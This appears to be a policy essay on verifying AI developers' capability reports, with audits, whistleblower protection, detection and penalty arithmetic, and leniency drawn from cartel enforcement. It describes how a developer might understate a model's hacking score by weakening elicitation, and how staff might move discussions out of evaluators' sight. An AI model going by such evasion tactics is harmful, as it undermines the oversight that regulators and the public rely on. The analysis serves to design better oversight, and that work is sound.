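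Government institutes mostly see what companies choose to show them. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release under voluntary agreements. The European Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate it. But these powers apply most clearly to models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company keeps internal.

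Illinois's AI safety law, SB 315, requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. Under that wording, each developer hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did.

### Trade secrets, security and lawsuits

Developers worry that auditors in their offices will learn too much. A remote tester sees a model's answers, but an auditor in the office might overhear how the engineers fixed a training problem, and even a one-sentence description of the fix could help a rival.

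Banking has dealt with similar worries. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms at the banks they inspect and have read-only access to the banks' systems. Some American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. An AI company could likewise keep auditors away from unrelated teams, log what they open and screen their notes before they leave. A waiting period could stop them from going straight to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that, under strict enough rules, an auditor may be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a rival. Working on site can also be safer than testing remotely, because the company doesn't have to send access credentials over the internet.

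It is harder to agree on what auditors may publish. Amodei has proposed letting a company redact commercially sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. A finding that a model can do far more than the company reported is both commercially sensitive and unfavourable. Redactions had already removed much of the evidence from METR's October assessment of Anthropic. To avoid this problem, the auditor could give the regulator the full report and tell the public only whether the company's own reports had been accurate.

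Some agreements might include an exit clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings. Charnock and colleagues discuss a version in which the public would still learn that the review took place, and when. Readers could then be suspicious if no report appeared, much as Milgrom's sceptical buyer would be.

Lawsuits are a more reasonable worry. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI auditor's report could end up in court too. While audits are voluntary, only developers that let auditors in take this risk, which is a good argument for requiring every frontier developer to be audited.

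Auditors also need someone to report serious findings to. Charnock and colleagues propose a senior employee responsible for safety, and then the board if the problem remains. This should work if a careless testing team produced the misleading score. If the chief executive ordered it, the auditor would need to report to the government, and Charnock and colleagues think that channel will be difficult to arrange while the assessments are voluntary.

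### If 200 people know

Employees can report an understatement without waiting for an auditor. If 200 people know that a reported score is misleading, and each independently has a 1% chance of telling the authorities in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

But colleagues' decisions are correlated, because they have the same managers and hear the same arguments, such as that a scandal would only help a less careful rival. Suppose a company is equally likely to have loyal staff, who each have a 0.1% chance of reporting, or discontented staff, who each have a 1.9% chance. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report is 18% with loyal staff and 98% with discontented staff, which averages to 58%.

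Fear makes each employee less likely to report. If each employee's chance of reporting fell from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one report in the original example would drop from 87% to 63%. Employees can lose money as well as their jobs. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising it and put their vested shares at risk. It abandoned the practice after Vox reported it, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. Even without such a threat, employees who expose the company may reduce the value of their own shares.

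Limiting employees' access to information can matter even more. One engineer might limit the model to a single attempt, another might remove its command line, and a third might write up the score, without any of them seeing the whole plan. If only 20 of the 200 realised that the result was misleading, the chance that at least one would report it would be 18% if each had a 1% chance of doing so, and less than 10% if each had a 0.5% chance. Developers have good security reasons for restricting information, so an auditor can't treat the restrictions as suspicious in themselves.

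Nor does a report settle the matter. The employee may have no documents, and the company can reply that he misunderstood the test.

### Which reports the law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that they reasonably believe the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Since SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, a safety tester who reported a falsified hacking score would probably be protected. An engineer on another team might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company, and must send monthly updates to anyone who does.

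SB 53 does not list journalists or outside evaluators among the people an employee can safely tell. An employee who thought a test was too weak would have clearer protection for telling the attorney general than for telling an outside evaluator such as METR.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects contractors and former employees, and sometimes people who go public, for example after the authorities have failed to act in time. If a company dismisses someone who made a protected report, it has to prove that it had another reason. The directive is less useful to an engineer in San Francisco, who would normally have to challenge a dismissal under American law.

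Existing federal protection comes mainly from securities law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies, now including Anthropic's, who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If someone's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the Securities and Exchange Commission also pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects. On a $100 million penalty, that would be $10 million to $30 million, perhaps enough to make up for a lost career. But these laws help only if the company misled investors, and a developer might mislead only its safety regulator.

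Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect people who report AI dangers unrelated to shareholders. Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. It later named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company's finding that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

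The researchers responded with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to Chan, Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

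OpenAI answered on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said its work required a high degree of trust but did not say what the researchers had shared.

Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee whose job is to brief an evaluator can still send it information he shouldn't. Outsiders can't judge without knowing what the information was. The early reports didn't identify the organisation that allegedly received it, so it's unclear whether the alleged leak was part of Korbak's dealings with METR.

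The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That is plausible whoever is right about the dismissals, since OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which disclosures were allowed. An engineer who thinks a test was too weak, but doesn't know whether telling an evaluator could get him fired, will probably keep quiet. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what its staff may tell outside evaluators. It will need such rules anyway if it keeps Altman's promise, as the three researchers urged.

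### Asking people directly

Baker and colleagues list six main ways to verify an AI agreement, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. In principle, each of these three could help with everything an inspector needs to check, from the results of a declared test to the existence of a hidden data centre.

They favour whistleblower programmes in which employees make narrowly defined reports to inspectors rather than to the public, which would also protect trade secrets. How well such programmes work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

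Interviews can draw information from employees who would never volunteer it, because once asked, they can keep the secret only by lying or refusing to answer. Suppose 20 of a company's 200 employees know about a misleading score, and each has a 10% chance of admitting it if asked. An auditor who interviewed ten of those 20 would have a 65% chance of hearing about it, but interviewing ten employees chosen at random from all 200 would give only about a 10% chance, because on average one of the ten would know. So the auditor should read the test logs before choosing whom to interview, to see who is likely to know.

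A company can coach its staff on what to say, as Volkswagen did before one employee ignored the script. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may also censor themselves around evaluators, or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see. Baker and colleagues suggest that better lie detection might one day help, but note that governments or companies could abuse it.

National intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without the developer's consent. They are most useful against foreign developers, since many countries restrict spying on their own citizens and companies. Their findings are hard for anyone else to check, as the dispute over DeepSeek's chips showed.

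## How much detection would make candour pay

The developer in the running example, whose model broke into 60 practice networks, would gain $130 million by reporting 40 if nobody ever found out. Rearranging the payoff condition shows how likely discovery has to be before honesty is the better choice:

p* = (R + C − M − D) / F

The part in brackets is the net gain from understating, and F is the loss after discovery. When F is $1 billion, p* is 13%. To make candour pay, a regulator can raise the chance of discovery above p*, or lower p* by increasing the penalty or reducing the gain.

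Discovery has to include proof, because a suspicion that never leads to a penalty does the developer little harm. Nobody knows how often a regulator would both discover an understatement and prove it. The nearest comparison is with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. Competition Policy International's *How To Catch A Thief* mentions a study that puts their detection rate as low as 13%. At that rate, a billion-dollar loss would leave the developer roughly indifferent between honesty and understatement.

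### What the developer has to lose

A fine of $1 million can't deter this developer, because even if discovery were certain, it would keep $129 million after paying. The table compares this fine with larger losses, using invented company sizes.

| What discovery costs | F | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| A $1 million fine | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| 3% of a $5 billion turnover | $150 million | 87% |
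| 3% of a $20 billion turnover | $600 million | 22% |
| A licence suspended for 20 days, at $50 million a day | $1 billion | 13% |
| 2% of customers lost for a year, from sales of $60 billion | $1.2 billion | 11% |
| A stock market listing that raises $76 billion instead of $80 billion | $4 billion | 3% |

A fine based on turnover grows with the size of the company, which may have little to do with its gain. A well-funded start-up with a turnover of $1 billion would pay at most $30 million, less than a quarter of the gain. A regulator could instead charge a multiple of the gain. If it caught 13% of cases, the fine would have to be about eight times the gain. Under the theory of optimal deterrence, as the American Antitrust Institute's *American Cartel Enforcement in Our Global Era* (2017) summarises it, the penalty should equal the expected net harm to others divided by the probability of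 detection and proof. If hiding the model's hacking ability caused $2 billion of expected harm, the penalty at a 13% detection rate would be about $15 billion.

The losses at the bottom of the table are large but uncertain. Investors might not react much, and a government might not want to suspend the licence of a developer whose models it relied on. If there were only a one-in-four chance of the 20-day suspension, F would in effect be $250 million and p* would rise to 52%.

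### Combining several checks

Suppose a regulator uses compute accounting, outside testing and a whistleblower programme, and each catches 30% of understatements. If the checks are independent, all three miss about 34% of understatements (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so together they catch about 66%. That is enough to deter the developer with a $20 billion turnover, but deterring the one with $5 billion would take six such checks. Baker and colleagues describe their six ways of verifying an agreement as "largely independent".

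The checks might not be independent, because a developer that is good at defeating one may be good at defeating them all. Suppose half of dishonest developers are careful and half are careless, and each check catches 5% of the careful ones and 55% of the careless ones. Each check still catches 30% on average, but the three together catch only about 53%. They catch 91% of the careless developers and 14% of the careful ones.

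Checks can also share a source of error. If the inspectors and the testers both rely on the developer's list of its models, the developer could defeat both by leaving a model off the list. And a check may not apply to every kind of understatement. Compute accounting can't expose weak elicitation, so the other two checks would have to, and they would catch 51% at best. A regulator gets more from adding a check that fails for different reasons, such as one based on a supplier's chip records, than from improving one that relies on the same list.

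### Why most flagged developers would be honest

Suppose 5% of developers understate their capabilities, and the three checks catch 66% of them but also wrongly flag 10% of honest developers. Among 1,000 hypothetical developers, 50 would be understating, and the checks would flag 33 of them. The checks would also flag 95 of the 950 honest developers, so only about 26% of flagged developers would be understating.

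Punishing every flagged developer would be unfair and would weaken the incentive to be honest. A developer that understated its capabilities would have a 66% chance of punishment and an honest one a 10% chance, so honesty would reduce the risk by only 56 percentage points. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) similarly argues that treaties are harder to sustain when false alarms are more frequent, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

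A flag should therefore lead to a closer inspection before any penalty. Suppose inspectors read the test logs and question the testers, confirming 80% of the real cases but also wrongly confirming 5% of the false ones. They would then penalise about 26 dishonest developers and 5 honest ones, so about 85% of those penalised would be guilty. Honesty would still reduce the risk of punishment by 52 percentage points. The regulator would keep nearly all of the deterrence while punishing about one-twentieth as many honest companies. This works only if the inspectors look at new evidence, since repeating a faulty test may produce the same error.

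Alternatively, the regulator could act only when at least two of the three checks raise a flag. If each check wrongly flags 3.5% of honest developers, about 76% of the developers the regulator acted against would have understated their capabilities. The regulator would catch only 22% of understatements, but that would be more than enough when p* is 13%.

Some developers will refuse the closer inspection. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a party that refuses is guilty, or treat the refusal as a separate, procedural violation. The second approach is safer because honest parties sometimes have reasons to refuse. Before the 2003 war, the United States misread both Iraq's resistance to inspections and the gaps in its records.

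### When inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s mainly to protect Saddam Hussein. To check for weapons, inspectors had to visit his palaces and question the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996.

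In Coe and Vaynman's model, an arms-control deal is possible only if inspections reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two states can't make a deal, even though both would gain from one. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

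A treaty can sometimes avoid the problem by limiting what inspectors see. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections. For one missile factory, American negotiators devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the site was banned, without revealing the design of the others.

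Companies face the same problem when the evidence of their honesty also contains valuable secrets. Test logs, for example, show how the engineers got the best performance out of the model. A developer has less to fear from a national regulator, which doesn't sell AI models, than a state has from an enemy's inspectors. The risk is greater if the regulator belongs to a foreign government that supports its own AI companies.

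Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that tells the inspecting side only whether the other side is complying, though both sides would have to trust it. For AI, this third party could test all of a developer's models and tell the regulator only whether any of them broke into more than 50 networks.

Heavier penalties also reduce how much inspectors need to see. They have to catch 13% of understatements if F is $1 billion, but only 2.6% if F is $5 billion. An honest developer that wants to protect its secrets might therefore prefer large fines and light inspections, as long as it trusts the regulator not to punish it by mistake.

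### Making honesty cheaper

Under the sliding scale described earlier, which adds $5 million of safeguards for every network, the developer would save $100 million by reporting 40, rather than the $300 million it saves under the sharp threshold. It would therefore lose $70 million by understating, even with no chance of discovery. A developer less dependent on investors, with M at $50 million, would still be tempted to understate, but p* would fall from 33% to 13%. The drawback is that a developer whose model really stopped at 40 networks would have to spend $200 million on safeguards, compared with nothing under the sharp threshold.

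Confidential reporting removes C from the calculation, because rivals wouldn't see the report. But it also removes M, because investors wouldn't see a low score and mark the company down for it. The developer's gain would become R − D, or $280 million, and p* would rise from 13% to 28%, so confidentiality makes understating more attractive in this example. It would make understating less attractive to a developer that worried more about rivals than about impressing investors. A regulator could restore some of the lost pressure by comparing the confidential report with what the developer tells investors and customers.

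Predictable procedures reduce R. A developer that reports 60 has to guess how officials will react. Suppose it fears a 10% chance that they will take its products offline, which would cost it $1 billion. That adds $100 million to the expected cost of honesty and raises p* to 23%. Such a fear would be reasonable after the Commerce Department's intervention against Anthropic in June 2026. Published criteria and a deadline for each decision would reduce the fear, and therefore R, even if the safeguards cost just as much.

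### Leniency for early disclosure

A developer that has already understated its model's capabilities may want to confess but fear the penalty. Suppose it thinks the regulator has a 20% chance of catching it, and the penalty F is $1 billion. Staying silent has an expected cost of $200 million, while confessing would cost $1 billion. If the regulator waived the penalty and only took back the $130 million gain, confessing would be cheaper than silence. But if the chance of being caught were 5%, silence would have an expected cost of only $50 million, and the developer would keep quiet despite the offer.

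Competition authorities have decades of experience with offering leniency in return for confession. In 1993, the United States made immunity automatic for only the first cartel member to confess. More than 50 other authorities have adopted similar programmes.

Researchers can't count undetected cartels, so they look for indirect signs that leniency works. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) studied 20 years of American cases and found a pattern consistent with better detection and deterrence. According to *Cartel destabilization effect of leniency programs* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2022), discoveries among Miller's 207 cartels peaked after the new leniency programme began and then fell back. Leniency would produce this pattern if it first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones, but the fall could also mean that the surviving cartels had become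 better at hiding.

Borrell and colleagues had a comparison group, because the EU introduced leniency in 1996 and Spain not until 2008. They compared changes in EU and Spanish cases up to 2018. The average life of detected cartels roughly doubled in the short run and halved in the long run. Theory predicts the initial rise, because leniency makes the weakest cartels break up at once and leaves the most durable ones for the authorities to find. The later fall suggests that leniency also deterred new cartels. The study couldn't show whether leniency made the best-hidden cartels more stable.

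Leniency seems to work best when companies already fear discovery. In *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, Zhou (2016) found that 54% of 338 leniency applications in EU cases decided between 1996 and 2014 came after an investigation had opened. The terms of leniency also matter. Before 2002, only 24% of detected cartels had produced an application before an investigation. That year, the EU guaranteed full immunity to the first company to provide evidence that early, and the share nearly tripled afterwards. Raids also prompted companies to confess to cartels in other markets, so an investigation into one AI model might lead a developer to correct its report on another.

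A competition authority can rely too heavily on confessions. *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?* (Harrington and Chang, 2015) shows in a theoretical model that leniency for firms that confess can increase the number of cartels if it draws staff away from other investigations. Firms might keep applying for leniency while the chance of catching the others fell. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023) reports that applications in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, and considers whether private lawsuits and administrative costs had made confessing less attractive. Applications later recovered somewhat, to 383 in 2023, the most since 2016 (OECD, 2025).

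This evidence applies only partly to AI developers. Each member of a cartel worries that another will confess first, but a developer that understates its model's capabilities has no partners, and the nearest equivalent is its staff. If the regulator rewarded the first employee to report an understatement, and offered the company leniency only until someone did, managers would have a reason to confess quickly.

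Companies can also game leniency. A developer could understate for a year, use the money it saved to get ahead, and confess shortly before inspectors arrived. The temptation could be large, since A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* notes that one member of a car-battery cartel avoided a reported $1.13 billion fine in 2025. Some companies are also experienced offenders. FREE Policy Briefs' *Repeat Offenders* counts 89 multiple offenders among the 510 cartel members that the European Commission fined between 1998 and 2014. The economist Catarina Marvão found that repeat offenders in EU cases received larger fine reductions than others.

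A regulator can make this strategy unprofitable by waiving the penalty but taking back the gain. A developer that planned to confess would then have to return its $130 million, and would risk the full penalty if someone exposed it first. The regulator could also offer leniency only once, and only before an investigation opens. A technical lead gained during the year of hiding is harder to take back, but the regulator could delay the developer's next launch by as long as the developer hid the score.
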